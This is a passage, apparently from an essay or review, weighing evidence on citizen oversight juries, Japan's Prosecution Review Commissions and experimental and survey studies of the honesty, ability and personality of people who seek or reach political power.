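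Opposing advocates may help less than Bagg assumes. The US Supreme Court has made a similar assumption, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, by treating cross-examination and opposing experts as safeguards in case a judge let bad science into a trial. In an experiment by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera, however, an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of the first expert whether that expert's research was good or bad. A company with a weak case could therefore hire an expert to cast doubt on sound evidence. Later experiments with fingerprint and firearms evidence found that some kinds of opposing testimony weakened the prosecution's forensic evidence, so the effect seems to depend on what the second expert says.

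Hans recommends giving jurors practical aids. In a mock trial about DNA evidence, jurors understood more when they had a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist to guide their decision. Discussion helped the less educated jurors most. She warns against picking only highly educated jurors, partly because people who know more science can be better at explaining away findings they dislike.

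All these studies measure juries against a standard that may be too low for Bagg's purposes. Hans compares juries with judges because a judge would otherwise decide the case, but only about 7% of federal judges have a science or technology degree. Hans and Michael Saks, in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, say that judges may also struggle to tell sound expert testimony from unsound. An oversight jury, however, would sometimes replace a panel of specialists. Research on trial juries shows that they do about as well as an educated generalist, but not how much worse they would do than a competition economist or a naval engineer.

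### Japan's review commissions

Japan already has something close to an oversight jury. Its Prosecution Review Commissions, which date from 1948, are each made up of eleven citizens drawn from the electoral roll. When prosecutors decide not to charge somebody, a victim can ask a commission to review the decision. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (2020) describes how the citizens question the prosecutors, call witnesses and take legal advice. Since 2009 they have been able to force a prosecution, but only if at least eight of them vote for it on two separate occasions.

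That is a demanding rule. If 55% of citizens who heard the evidence would favour a charge, and each voted independently, a panel would reach eight votes about 19% of the time, and two panels in a row would do so about 4% of the time. With 80% support, the figures would be 84% and 70%. A legislature worried about rash juries could copy the rule, though this would let doubtful decisions stand.

By the time of the article, the commissions had forced nine prosecutions of thirteen people. Courts had convicted two of those people, a small-town mayor who was fined about $90 for assault and a teacher who had injured a pupil in a judo class. Japanese courts normally convict nearly everyone prosecutors charge. Prosecutors take the acquittals as proof that they were right not to charge. The record is hard to interpret, because these were cases that professionals had thought too weak, and a reasonable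 charge can still fail at trial.

The commissions' influence on prosecutors may matter more. Between 1949 and 2001, prosecutors brought charges in about 7% of the cases that a commission asked them to reconsider. From 2002 to 2017 the figure was 22%, though the article attributes the rise largely to growing concern for victims. Still, the commissions upheld nearly 80% of the decisions they reviewed in 2011.

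The best-known case was a technical one about the meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant after the 2011 tsunami. Prosecutors declined to charge executives of TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. Two commissions disagreed with the prosecutors, and three former executives went on trial for negligence. The evidence included company emails and memos about the danger of a tsunami, and a 2002 government report that predicted waves higher than the plant's sea wall. The court thought the prediction unreliable and acquitted all three in 2019. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* argues that the court was wrong, but that the trial was still worth holding because it revealed facts the public had not known.

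Goodman, in *Prosecution Review Commissions, the Public Interest, and the Rights of the Accused*, objects that no one can review the commissions' power to compel a prosecution. He also fears that citizens may face retribution and that people may manipulate the process for political ends. These objections are stronger against a body that can put a person on trial for years than against one that can only send a contract back to the ministry.

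### Money, framing and slow failures

A company that can outspend the other side doesn't have to corrupt a jury with the rewards after service that worry Landa and Pevnick. Bagg would build on schemes that repay successful challengers, but these help only those who can afford to lose. A citizens' group that spends $500,000 on a case with a 40% chance of success should expect to lose $300,000 on average, while the patrol-boat company has a $900 million contract to defend. The state could fund a permanent challenger, but somebody would have to appoint its head, and the industry would try to influence that appointment. The company also holds most of the documents, so a challenger without the power to demand records might never find the memo that decides the case. In the TEPCO case, prosecutors had not even used search warrants.

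Whoever writes the question has power too. "Did the company manipulate officials?" and "Does the contract harm the public?" can produce opposite verdicts on the same evidence, and jurors cannot substitute their own question. Bagg accepts that a legislature might design the juries in a biased way, but replies that it could do the same to any form of oversight. That is true, but an inspector or a judge often has more freedom to follow the evidence beyond the original complaint. The choice of place also matters. Japanese prosecutors moved the TEPCO case from Fukushima to Tokyo a few hours before announcing that they would bring no charges, so residents of Tokyo, rather than people who had lived near the plant, reviewed the decision.

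Many oversight failures also cannot be traced to one bad decision. An agency may have too few inspectors, or it may approve fifty small exemptions that are each defensible but together make a rule worthless. Bagg suggests that a body drawn by lot could examine a whole agency over several months. Such a review might catch these problems, but the members would need more training, and their trainers would regain some of the influence he wanted to deny them.

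*Bagg* (2022), a post on the pro-sortition blog Equality by Lot, argues that Bagg has already conceded too much. It calls his ideas elitist and the role he gives bodies drawn by lot "strictly curtailed". Bagg replies that a legislature drawn by lot promises more but would deliver little, because it would always depend on facilitators.

He worries more that another body with a veto will obstruct reform. A jury that can only cancel official decisions helps anyone who wants to keep things as they are, and a polluter could appeal against a new emissions limit as easily as residents could appeal against a permit. If juries could also review refusals to act, as Japan's commissions do, residents could appeal when the agency decides not to set a limit.

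## Evidence on the honesty and motives of people who seek power

Guerrero's legislatures and Bagg's juries could be worth having even if politicians were as honest as everyone else, so the claim that the wrong people seek power needs its own evidence. Real elections provide very little, because nobody can see how the losers, or the people who never stood, would have behaved in office. Economists have tried to find out by creating small positions of power in the laboratory, letting people pay or compete for them, and asking everyone what they would do with the power if they got it. They have also given students a chance to cheat at dice and then asked them what jobs they wanted.

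### Liars in a nomination race

Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider (2020), in *Honesty and Self-Selection into Cheap Talk*, tested whether dishonest people compete harder for office. "Cheap talk" is economists' term for statements that are free to make and not binding, such as most campaign promises.

They began with a model. In each of two parties, two politicians compete for the nomination by spending money, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total. A politician who spends 60 points against a rival's 40 therefore wins 60% of the time. The two nominees then promise to pass part of a public budget on to the voters. Whoever wins the election decides how much to hand over and keeps the rest, plus a fixed reward for holding office. Nothing compels the winner to keep the promise, but many people dislike lying, and some dislike it more than others. If the winner hands over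 no more than they promised, office is worth this much to them:

*W* + *B* − *T* − (*β*/2) × (*P* − *T*)²/*P*

Here *W* is the fixed reward, *B* is the budget, *P* is the promise and *T* is the amount the winner hands over. The last term is the discomfort of breaking the promise, and *β* measures how strongly the winner feels it. A winner whose *β* is 1 or less hands over nothing. A winner with a higher *β* does best by handing over *P* × (1 − 1/*β*), which is half the promise when *β* is 2.

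Suppose the budget is 270 points, the fixed reward is 50, and both nominees promise 240. A nominee who doesn't mind lying at all would keep everything, so office is worth 320 points to them. A nominee with a *β* of 2 would hand over 120 points and feel the broken promise as a loss of another 60, so office is worth only 140 to them. Voters can't tell the two apart because they made the same promise, so each has an even chance of winning. The nominee who doesn't mind lying should therefore be willing to spend much more on the nomination. Thrasymachus makes this point about unjust men in the *Republic*.

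The model predicts that if voters can't see what the politicians spent, those who mind lying less will spend more, with one fragile exception. If voters can see it, heavy spending signals dishonesty, and liars may spend less to avoid revealing themselves. But Fehrler and colleagues point out that real people might do the opposite. Someone who cares about fairness might spend a lot to keep a selfish rival out, much as Plato's good men take office for fear of worse rulers.

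The experiment took place at the University of Konstanz in 2015 and 2016 with 308 people, whose average age was 22. In each of 20 rounds, groups of four politicians and three voters played the game with the budget and reward given above, and each politician had 100 points to spend on the nomination. Politicians stated what they would promise and what they would hand over before they knew whether they had won, so the experimenters could compare winners with losers. The experimenters paid participants for one randomly chosen round at €0.20 a point, which made office worth up to €64.

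When voters couldn't see the spending, politicians lied by about 7.5 points more and transferred about 6 points less for each extra 10 points they spent. The same pattern appeared in all six sessions. Heavy spenders may have done this because they had less money left and wanted to make up the loss. To test this, the experimenters didn't charge politicians for their spending in about half of the rounds, chosen at random, and told them so before they made their promises. The pattern was just as strong in those rounds.

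The politicians who were more likely to win the nomination therefore tended to be the ones who would give voters less. Fehrler and colleagues put the expected gap between what the winners and losers of the nomination contests would give voters at about 9% of the average transfer. Choosing between the two rivals by lot would give voters the average of the two amounts, so on these figures it would raise transfers by half the gap, or a little under 5%. If the bigger spender always won the nomination, the gap would be about 30%, and choosing by lot would raise transfers by about 15%.

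In the other half of the sessions, voters saw how much each nominee had spent. They expected less from heavy spenders and elected them less often. The gap in transfers between winners and losers of the nomination fell from 10.4 points to 0.6, a statistically significant drop. The link between spending and lying was no longer statistically significant, but it was not significantly weaker than when spending was hidden, and voters did not receive significantly more on average. Fehrler and colleagues call the evidence for transparency inconclusive. If transparency does work, publishing what candidates spend would be a much smaller reform than abolishing elections.

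The game ended once the winner had divided the budget, so winners did not face re-election, which the *Federalist* essay regards as the main safeguard. The experiment therefore most closely resembles an official's last term. Spending was also a poor predictor of any one person's honesty, since it accounted for only about 3% of the variation in transfers, and many heavy spenders would have treated voters well.

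### Dice in Bangalore and Copenhagen

Klaas's contrast between Indian and Danish students comes from two studies. In the first, *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2013) recruited 669 final-year students from seven universities in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results, earning more money for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but honest rolls would total 147 on average and exceed about 172 only one time in a hundred. About a third of the students reported totals above that level.

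The students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. Students who behaved less generously in another task were also more likely to want one. But two other measures of dishonesty, a game in which one player could deceive the other and direct questions about attitudes to bribery, did not predict what jobs students wanted.

To test whether cheating at dice for a few rupees is related to corruption in office, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses. Hanna and another colleague had checked the nurses' attendance at random over two years for a separate experiment. Nurses who scored above the group's median were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, which makes the dice more convincing as a measure of dishonesty on the job. Yet the nurses cheated much less than the students, with only 9% of them scoring above the one-in-a-hundred level. The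 two groups differed in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the gap is a reason not to assume that people who have government jobs cheat as much as people who want them.

Hanna and Wang also asked whether civil service examinations select more corrupt applicants. They assume that in India ability raises pay in private companies but not in government. An able person who prefers government must therefore expect something else from it, such as the satisfaction of public service or bribes, so an examination that picks the ablest applicants might also pick the most corrupt. They found no sign of this. Cheating predicted a preference for government about equally well among able and less able students, which also means that testing applicants' ability would not keep the cheats out.

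Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, adapted the method for Denmark, which international surveys regularly rank as the least corrupt country. In December 2014 they invited 3,000 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen to take part online. The students won money by guessing the result of a die roll, but they saw the roll before they reported their guess. The researchers estimated how often each student lied by counting how often that student claimed to have guessed correctly. Between 14% and 17% hardly cheated, and between 17% and 23% cheated nearly every time.

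In Copenhagen, students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less often than the rest. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped a great deal. These students are more relevant to Danish government than most samples of undergraduates would be, because people with degrees in the students' three fields or closely related ones hold about 60% of the state's administrative jobs, and about 40% of members of parliament have a degree in one of the three.

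### Why the two countries differ

Barfort and colleagues think that pay is a large part of the reason honest students were more likely to prefer government jobs. Danish government jobs pay less than the private jobs open to the same graduates, and the dishonest students cared more about money. The honest ones gave more away in a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another. Controlling for generosity and the importance students placed on pay reduced the link between honesty and preferring government by 30%. The researchers also asked students which job they would take at various hypothetical salaries, and their answers implied that higher public pay would have attracted more of the dishonest ones.

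Existing corruption probably also affects who seeks government jobs. Someone willing to take bribes has more to gain from a government job if officials can take them with little risk, but would do better in a bank if bribery is rare and risky. Each pattern could sustain itself, because honest recruits help keep an administration honest and dishonest ones make it more attractive to other dishonest people. Denmark does have opportunities for corruption. Courts there have convicted more than ten public employees of taking bribes from the IT company Atea, mostly as gifts such as paid trips.

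This explanation fits both countries, but two countries aren't enough to establish it. India and Denmark differ in wealth, the security of government jobs and much else, and no experimenter has varied the amount of corruption to see who applies. Other studies have mixed results. Barfort and colleagues mention one that found more dishonesty at an Indian university that prepares students for public service than at another university, and an Indonesian one that found no link between wanting a government job and paying bribes in a game. Hanna and Wang describe a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues in which higher government wages attracted more able applicants, who described themselves as no less public-spirited. Klaas's advice to offer decent pay may therefore work in some places and backfire in others.

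The Danish result rules out a universal law that people who seek public office are less honest than those who don't. If applicants are more honest than other people, a draw from the whole population would put more dishonest people in government than a draw from the applicants would. Whether choosing by lot would make government more honest therefore depends on the country and the post. Both studies also measured interest in government jobs in general, many of which give little control over anyone.

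### Paying for power that brings no profit

Someone might run for office for the salary, to pass a particular law, or because they enjoy deciding what happens to other people. The last motive worries Klaas in his story about the homeowners' association. Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman isolated this motive in the Power Game, an experiment published in 2020. A player could pay a fee to set another player's earnings at anything from nothing to $16.30. The power brought the buyer no money, and neither player learned whose decision had counted, so buyers could not hope for thanks or status either.

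Some people paid, and some of them valued the power itself as well as the result. Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, changed the game to find out more about what buyers do with the power. The participants were 193 students at the University of Arizona. In each of 11 rounds, a student and their partner started with $12.30 each. The student could spend up to $2 on power, and the more they spent, the more they could change their partner's earnings. In one version, each dollar bought the right to raise or lower the partner's earnings by up to $2. In other versions, students could only raise them or only lower them.

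Gidseg sorted the students into four types. Benevolent students never lowered their partner's earnings, and malevolent students never raised them. Capricious students raised them at least once and lowered them at least once. Students who bought power no more than once counted as selfish, because they almost always kept their money. The last column of the table gives each type's share of all the money students spent on power, calculated from Gidseg's averages.

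| Type | Share of students | Average spending per round | Average effect on partner | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 28% | $0.56 | +$0.89 | 27% |
| Capricious | 37% | $0.93 | +$0.40 | 58% |
| Malevolent | 10% | $0.85 | −$1.11 | 15% |
| Selfish | 24% | $0.03 | +$0.08 | 1% |

Capricious students spent significantly more than benevolent ones. Malevolent students also spent more on average, but there were only 20 of them and the difference was not statistically significant. Gidseg concludes that benevolent people would lose to capricious ones in a competition for power.

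The harm is smaller than this suggests. If people received power in proportion to what they spent, as in the Konstanz nomination race, the malevolent would have 15% of the power instead of 10%, and the capricious would have 58% instead of 37%. The benevolent would keep almost exactly their share of the population, and the selfish would drop out. Partners would gain about 31 cents on average, the same as if everyone had an equal share of power, because the selfish students had hardly any effect on their partners.

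A compulsory draw, however, would give power to people who would never have bought it. Nobody knows exactly how they would use it, but there are some hints that they would use it well. About a third of the selfish students bought power once, and every one of them used it to help. In a separate task, only 3% of the selfish students' choices left both players worse off, compared with 10% to 12% for the other types. Gidseg suggests that the selfish might make the best power-holders. This is close to Plato's view of people who don't want to rule, except that it leaves out the education he thought they needed.

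Many students seemed to want the power more than anything they could do with it. They left unused about a quarter of the power they had bought, even though they could have paid less for the same result. Many also paid to control their partner's "points", which were worth nothing. Gidseg later let buyers choose between the result they had paid for and leaving both players with $12.30, and most chose the $12.30. It made no difference whether the partner would find out what they had done.

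The students had little reason to seek power for good purposes, since both players got the same amount if neither bought power. In real life, a decent person may run for office to stop a worse one from winning. Gidseg accepts that this could bring forward more benevolent people than the game did.

### Who wants to decide for others

Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, went beyond student samples by recruiting 1,800 people aged 18 to 55 online, 300 each from the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico. Participants first chose several times between giving two strangers 2,000 points each and giving one of them 3,000 and the other a different amount. The researchers adjusted that amount until the participant thought the two options equally good. For example, one person might consider 2,000 each just as good as 3,000 for one stranger and 1,600 for the other.

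The participant then faced the same pair of options for two new strangers, and could either pick one or leave the choice to someone else. Because the participant thought the options equally good, the only reason to care who chose was a liking or dislike for choosing. Of the 1,514 people for whom the researchers could find an equally good pair, 41.4% gave up some of their own earnings to make the choice themselves, 18.8% gave up money to avoid choosing, and 39.8% would not pay either way.

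The payers gave up an average of 8.2% of their 2,000 points, worth about 14 pence. The average taste for power was positive in all six countries, but more than three times as strong in Mexico as in the United States. Culture may therefore affect how many people want power, as well as which jobs they want it in.

This design can't show directly whether people who pay for power use it worse, because they were choosing between options they liked equally. But the first stage shows that people who would pay more for power cared less about equality between the two strangers and more about the total. The difference was small. Somebody who cared only about the total would pay about 33 points (3 pence) more than somebody who would accept an unequal split only if neither stranger got less than 2,000. Caring about the total also isn't a sign of bad character, since many economists would defend it.

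Their political opinions give more reason for concern. Those who paid for power were more favourable to government by the army or by a strong leader who ignores parliament, and less favourable to democracy. They also scored higher on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of how much people approve of some groups ranking above others. They were no more favourable than others to government by experts. They held more conservative views on social and economic questions too, though that is not evidence about their fitness for office. These are all opinions expressed in a survey, and the researchers did not test whether people who held them would abuse authority.

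### Candidates who plan to share less

Voters may care about generosity as well as honesty. In *The Puzzle of Political Ambition and Prosociality*, Cassar, Pate and Rigdon (2026) studied whether generous people want to be leaders. They put 320 students at the University of Alabama and Loyola Marymount University in groups of five, where they earned money by adding up numbers. Each group elected a leader, who received a $2 bonus and whose score helped determine everyone's pay.

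To measure ambition, the experimenters gave every student 50 tokens in a lottery that picked two candidates from each group. Students could pay up to $1 to raise their tokens to 95 or cut them to 5. The two candidates could send the group a short message before the vote. After one election, the group held another in which the leader could give up to half of their own earnings to the lowest earner. Every student said in advance how much they would share if they won.

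The chance to share raised average willingness to run slightly, from 6.2 to 6.4 on a ten-point scale. But students who gave away more in a $5 dictator game before the elections were less willing to run, by about a quarter of a point for each extra dollar. Willingness was also lower among students who planned to share more as leaders, by slightly more than that for each extra 10 percentage points.

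The link with the dictator game came mainly from women. Each extra dollar given went with a fall of nearly half a point among women, but there was almost no relationship among men. The result for women weakened when Cassar and colleagues allowed for task scores, confidence and attitudes to risk. They found no clear difference between the sexes for planned sharing. The evidence therefore suggests that people who seek office would share a little less with the worst off, but it is too weak to show that this holds for both men and women.

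Students who were better at adding were also more willing to run. Since the leader's score raised everyone's pay, a group that chose its leader by lot might get someone more generous but worse at the job. The first election didn't allow sharing, so the group would have gained nothing from that generosity.

### How much difference this makes to the pool

Outside Denmark, most of the differences are in the direction Plato expected, but they are small. In Konstanz, the correlation between spending on the nomination and the amount a politician would hand over was about −0.17, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one. The correlation between generosity and willingness to run in the American elections was slightly weaker.

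Suppose, as a rough model, that honesty and eagerness for office both follow bell curves with this correlation of −0.17, and that the least honest tenth of the population is unfit. If the keenest tenth of the population applied for a post, about 16% of the applicants would be unfit. If only the keenest one in a thousand applied, about 24% would be, and the unfit would be 2.8 times as likely to apply as everyone else. That ratio is still too low for a compulsory draw to do better in the earlier example, where a screen stopped most unfit applicants and the ratio had to exceed four and a half.

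That calculation is sensitive to the correlation. If the correlation were about −0.25, the unfit would be about four and a half times as likely to be among the keenest one in a thousand, and the draw would roughly match the screen. The true correlation could easily be that strong, because one decision in a game is a noisy measure of somebody's honesty, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. The case for the lot is therefore stronger for posts that attract only the most ambitious people than for those that attract many ordinary applicants. It also depends on the institution, because a post that offers chances for private profit, and whose applicants can hide what they spent to get it, probably attracts a worse pool than a modestly paid one under close scrutiny.

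Most of the evidence comes from students playing for small sums, and the online participants gave up only pennies. Larger rewards might attract more dishonest people, or might make honest people compete harder. The games also leave out party loyalty, years of campaigning and the risk of public disgrace. Only the study of Indian nurses connects cheating in one of these games with misconduct in a real job, and it did not involve politicians. Hanna and Wang collected contact details for their students, and for the students' relatives and friends, so that they could find out years later which students had gone into government.

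## Evidence on the personality and ability of people who reach power

Few of the people in those experiments will ever hold office, but other researchers have studied real candidates, office-holders and managers. Someone who ends up with power has usually wanted a post, run or applied for it, and won it. Research on these people has to separate the three stages, because a trait that helps at one may not matter at the next. In the earlier formula, wanting and running determine how likely each group is to apply, and winning is passing the screen. The evidence on ability is much stronger than the evidence on character, and more favourable to politicians.

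### Swedish politicians and their siblings

A standard economic reason to expect mediocre politicians is that able people give up more income by entering politics. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) tests this by linking everyone who ran for the Swedish parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010, more than 200,000 people, to government registers covering the whole population.

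The most useful records come from military service. Sweden tested about 90% of the men born between 1951 and 1980, nearly all at 18 or 19, before university or a political career could affect their results. A written test of reasoning gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9. Psychologists then interviewed those who scored 5 or more and gave them a leadership score on the same scale, based on their social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. The men had good reason to try hard, because better results led to more rewarding postings.

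The last column of the table is an estimate. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group.

| Group | Average cognitive score | Average leadership score | Share with a cognitive score of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men tested | 5.1 | 5.3 | 23% |
| Council candidates who lost | 5.6 | 5.6 | 32% |
| Councillors | 6.0 | 5.9 | 40% |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.5 | 48% |
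| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 6.8 | 54% |

Members of parliament scored 0.84 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, so one of them would outscore a man picked at random about 72% of the time. Women did not take the tests, but Dal Bó and colleagues compared people's earnings with those of others of the same sex, age, education and line of work. On that measure, women in politics stood out from the population at least as much as men in politics did.

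Most of the councillors' advantage existed before anyone voted. With about three losing candidates for every winner, the average candidate's cognitive score works out to about 5.7, two-thirds of the way from the average man to the average councillor. Self-selection can't explain all of this advantage, because Swedish parties decide who goes on their lists and in what order. Dal Bó and colleagues found that parties tended to give the top places to their most able candidates, and did so more consistently where elections were close.

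Family privilege alone does not explain why Swedish politicians score well, because councillors also outscore their own brothers and sisters. Their lead over their siblings was 70% as large as their lead over the population on the cognitive test, and 78% as large on the leadership score. Councillors' fathers also had almost the same spread of incomes as other men of their generation. Swedish elections therefore picked able people without favouring the children of the rich. A lottery would, however, correct the underrepresentation of women, who held only a quarter of mayoralties, and of people born abroad, who held fewer than 3% but made up about 14% of the population.

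Choosing by lot would make people in power less able on average. A council drawn from all adults would be of average ability, and the loss would be greatest in the most powerful posts, where the politicians were furthest above average. Supporters of the lot can reply that members need only enough ability to do the work, and that Guerrero would give them three years to learn one subject. That reply is fair for a council but weaker for a mayor, who has nobody of equal rank to make up for what she lacks.

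Sweden may also be unusually good at attracting able people to politics. Candidates spend almost none of their own money on campaigns, and a mayor's salary is typically in the top 5% of earnings. Able people joined even when their party had almost no chance of winning a full-time post, so many of them must have had reasons other than money. A country with expensive campaigns and weak parties might attract much less able politicians, and Dal Bó and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply everywhere.

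None of these scores measures honesty. The psychologists judged whether a young man was mature and steady enough to lead soldiers, which is a poor guide to whether he would take a bribe at fifty. Ability can also make a dishonest official more dangerous, because it helps him hide what he does. The Swedish study is therefore strong evidence against choosing by lot if "unfit" means incompetent, but it provides little evidence about the older worry about bad character.

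### Dark traits and political ambition

Psychologists have studied character mainly through the dark triad, the three traits that worry Grant and Klaas. Narcissistic people crave admiration and overrate themselves, people high in psychopathy feel little remorse or sympathy and tend to act on impulse, and Machiavellian people scheme. Everyone has these traits to some degree, and a high score on a questionnaire is not a diagnosis.

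All three Dark Triad traits have some connection with wanting office. *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition* (Peterson and Palmer, 2019) found that more Machiavellian respondents had more political ambition, expected to enjoy campaigning more and were more confident of winning. More narcissistic respondents were more likely to feel qualified and to have thought about running. *Do we only have narcissists to choose from?* (Sendinc and Hatemi, 2023) used a nationally representative American survey that measured narcissism by asking people whether they were narcissists. Those who agreed more strongly were more likely to have actually run for office.

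*Too honest and humble to run for office?* (van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study, surveyed 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland in 2022. Participants completed a short questionnaire on six broad traits, including honesty-humility. People who score high on this trait tend to be sincere, fair and modest, and not greedy. The researchers then estimated how answers to four questions about politics varied with honesty-humility, after allowing for sex, age, education, income, interest in politics and other differences.

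| | At the lowest honesty-humility score | At the highest score | Change from a fairly low score to a fairly high one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had thought about running | 38% | 13% | −6 points |
| Felt at least somewhat qualified | 65% | 29% | −9 points |
| Had been asked to run | 14% | 6% | −2 points |
| Had run | 21% | 2% | −3 points |

Hardly anyone is at either of the extremes in the first two columns of figures. The last column is more realistic, since it compares somebody a quarter of the way up the population with somebody three-quarters of the way up. Honesty-humility was the only one of the six traits consistently linked with all four answers.

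If honesty-humility follows a bell curve, these figures imply that the least honest tenth of the population would be roughly 2.3 times as likely to have run as everyone else, and would supply about a fifth of the candidates. In the earlier example, a compulsory draw does better than the screen only when this ratio is above 4.5. At 2.3, about 5% of those who passed the screen would be unfit, compared with 10% of those drawn by lot.

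That comparison assumes that candidates are screened effectively. Parties mainly do this screening in most of these countries, but people who had been asked to run scored lower on honesty-humility. Van de Wardt and colleagues can't tell whether recruiters liked such people or such people had promoted themselves, but either way the invitations didn't offset self-selection. Voters may do better if they can recognise honest candidates, since earlier research that Van de Wardt and colleagues cite found that people prefer politicians with more honesty-humility than they have themselves.

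The link with dishonesty may be weaker than it looks. The trait includes modesty, so people who think well of themselves score lower even if they would never cheat anyone, and they naturally also feel more qualified for office. The survey also relied on people's own accounts. More respondents said they had run (773) than said anyone had asked them to (599). Some may have invented a candidacy to sound impressive, and such people may well score low on sincerity.

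In an earlier Danish study, by contrast, candidates for parliament rated themselves higher on honesty-humility than the general population did. Candidates have a motive to describe themselves as honest, even in a survey. But Danish parties may also screen candidates for parliament more carefully than those for minor offices. The result also fits the finding that honest Danish students were more likely to prefer government jobs.

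### Getting ahead at work

Managers are not elected, but other people still choose them. A 2019 meta-analysis by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined the results of 92 studies of psychopathy and leadership. People with psychopathic tendencies were "somewhat more likely to become leaders", Credé told Iowa State University (2018), but he said there was no evidence that psychopaths fill executive suites. People with these tendencies were also slightly less effective as leaders, according to Medical News Today.

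The links were weak. With a correlation of 0.1, for example, which psychologists usually call small, if a tenth of people became leaders, the most psychopathic tenth of the population would hold about 13% of the leadership posts instead of 10%. But a good selection process ought to give them well under 10%. In a summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, the researchers write that organisations are failing to screen such people out, at least among men. Women who behaved in the same ways were penalised.

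Most studies of this kind measure personality and power at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *People with disagreeable personalities ... do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work* by finding people who had filled in personality questionnaires as students at American universities about 14 years earlier. They registered their analysis in advance and asked 457 of these people how much influence they had at work, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and where they stood in the hierarchy.

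Sociable and assertive students had gained more power. Those one standard deviation above average in extraversion ended up about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in power, at roughly the 60th percentile instead of the 50th. Those one standard deviation above average in disagreeableness ended up at about the 52nd percentile, which can't be distinguished from no effect, and the data make anything above about the 56th unlikely. Disagreeable people did no better in organisations with a combative culture.

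A second study of 214 people had almost identical results and suggests why. This time co-workers also rated each person's power and behaviour. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which went with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which went with having less. The two effects roughly cancelled out. However, the participants supplied the co-workers' email addresses, and unpleasant managers are unlikely to have chosen people they had mistreated.

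Anderson and colleagues do not find this result wholly reassuring, because it means companies promote nasty people as often as nice ones. Their results also leave out an important group, people who are dishonest but charming. Disagreeableness covers coldness and quarrelling as well as selfishness and deceit, so a charming manager who fiddles the accounts might not score very high on it. The political surveys are more likely to identify such people. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly apply to elections, although he suspects disagreeable politicians also struggle to keep allies.

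The findings from workplaces and from politics can both be true. In a company, most people start at the bottom and others decide who rises, so colleagues have years to find out who is unpleasant. A political candidate has to step forward and claim to be better than the alternatives, often in front of strangers, which seems to put modest people off.

### Describing the same office differently

If modest or public-spirited people stay away because of what they think politics is like, describing the job differently might bring them in. Gulzar and Khan (2024) tested this in *Good Politicians*, in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province in north-west Pakistan, before the first elections to new village councils in May 2015. Each council had 10 to 15 members and typically about $20,000 a year to spend on local projects. Candidates could not use party names.

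Fieldworkers from a local organisation visited 9,310 people, effectively all men, in 192 villages. They picked households more or less at random, so most of the people they met had no particular plans to run. In 48 villages they explained only when the election was and how to run. In another 72 they added that councillors could improve schools and clinics and protect the rights of the poor. In the remaining 72 they said instead that councillors would gain respect, influence and useful connections. They gave these messages in private conversations, at public meetings, or both.

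Of those who heard about personal benefits, 2.1% ran for the council. Among those who heard about helping the village, the share who ran was 1.8 percentage points higher, nearly double. About 2.2% of this second group won a seat, compared with 1.0% of the first, so voters were evidently willing to elect such people once they ran.

A year later, Gulzar and Khan compared how each council divided its budget among four categories of spending with how residents would have divided it. If *B* is the percentage that the council spent on a category and *C* is the percentage that residents wanted, the gap is:

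gap = √(sum of (*B* − *C*)² over the four categories)

Residents mostly wanted services such as water, sewerage and health care, while councils mostly built roads and similar infrastructure. Suppose residents want 70% of the budget spent on services and 30% on infrastructure, but the council spends 20% on services and 80% on infrastructure. The gap is then √(50² + 50²), or about 71, close to the average in villages that heard about personal benefits. In villages that heard about helping others, the average gap was 9.4 points smaller. The council in this example could narrow its gap by that much by moving about 7% of its budget from infrastructure to services. Residents of the villages that heard about helping others were also 17 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with the projects their council chose.

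The experiment changed the councils' membership only slightly. Fieldworkers approached about 48 people in each village, so the difference in election rates amounts to about six extra councillors for every ten villages. That seems too few to alter a budget, but some gained influential positions. The sample produced about one additional council leader for every three villages, and its members were more likely to propose projects that the council adopted. The public meetings may also have changed what villagers expected of every councillor, including those the fieldworkers never met.

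Private conversations alone had no detectable effect. The message raised the rate of candidacy when people heard it in public, and raised it most, by 3.8 percentage points, when they heard it both publicly and privately, perhaps because neighbours then urged suitable people to run. Candidates in these villages more often said that their community had nominated them, and the message also drew in more people who had seemed public-spirited in their answers to an earlier survey question. J-PAL's *Motivating Citizens to Seek Political Office in Pakistan* offers another explanation, that the message attracted better-educated candidates. If so, the councils may have improved as much because of their members' ability as because of their motives.

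Compared with basic information alone, the message about helping others raised candidacy by about one percentage point and the message about status lowered it by about as much, so part of the difference between them came from the status message discouraging people from running. Neither change was clearly more than chance. Gulzar and Khan registered their plans for studying candidacy and election in advance, but not their plans for studying budgets, so the budget result needs to be replicated. That result also measures responsiveness to residents, and a council could follow residents' wishes closely while taking bribes from builders.

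Even so, this is the best evidence that a country can improve a pool of candidates without a lottery. Like a lottery, the method reached people who would probably never have come forward, because fieldworkers approached them. But those people could say no, as about 96% of them in effect did, and voters could still reject the rest. The approach therefore keeps the screening that a draw would give up, and requires little more than some visits and a village meeting.

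### Appointed overseers

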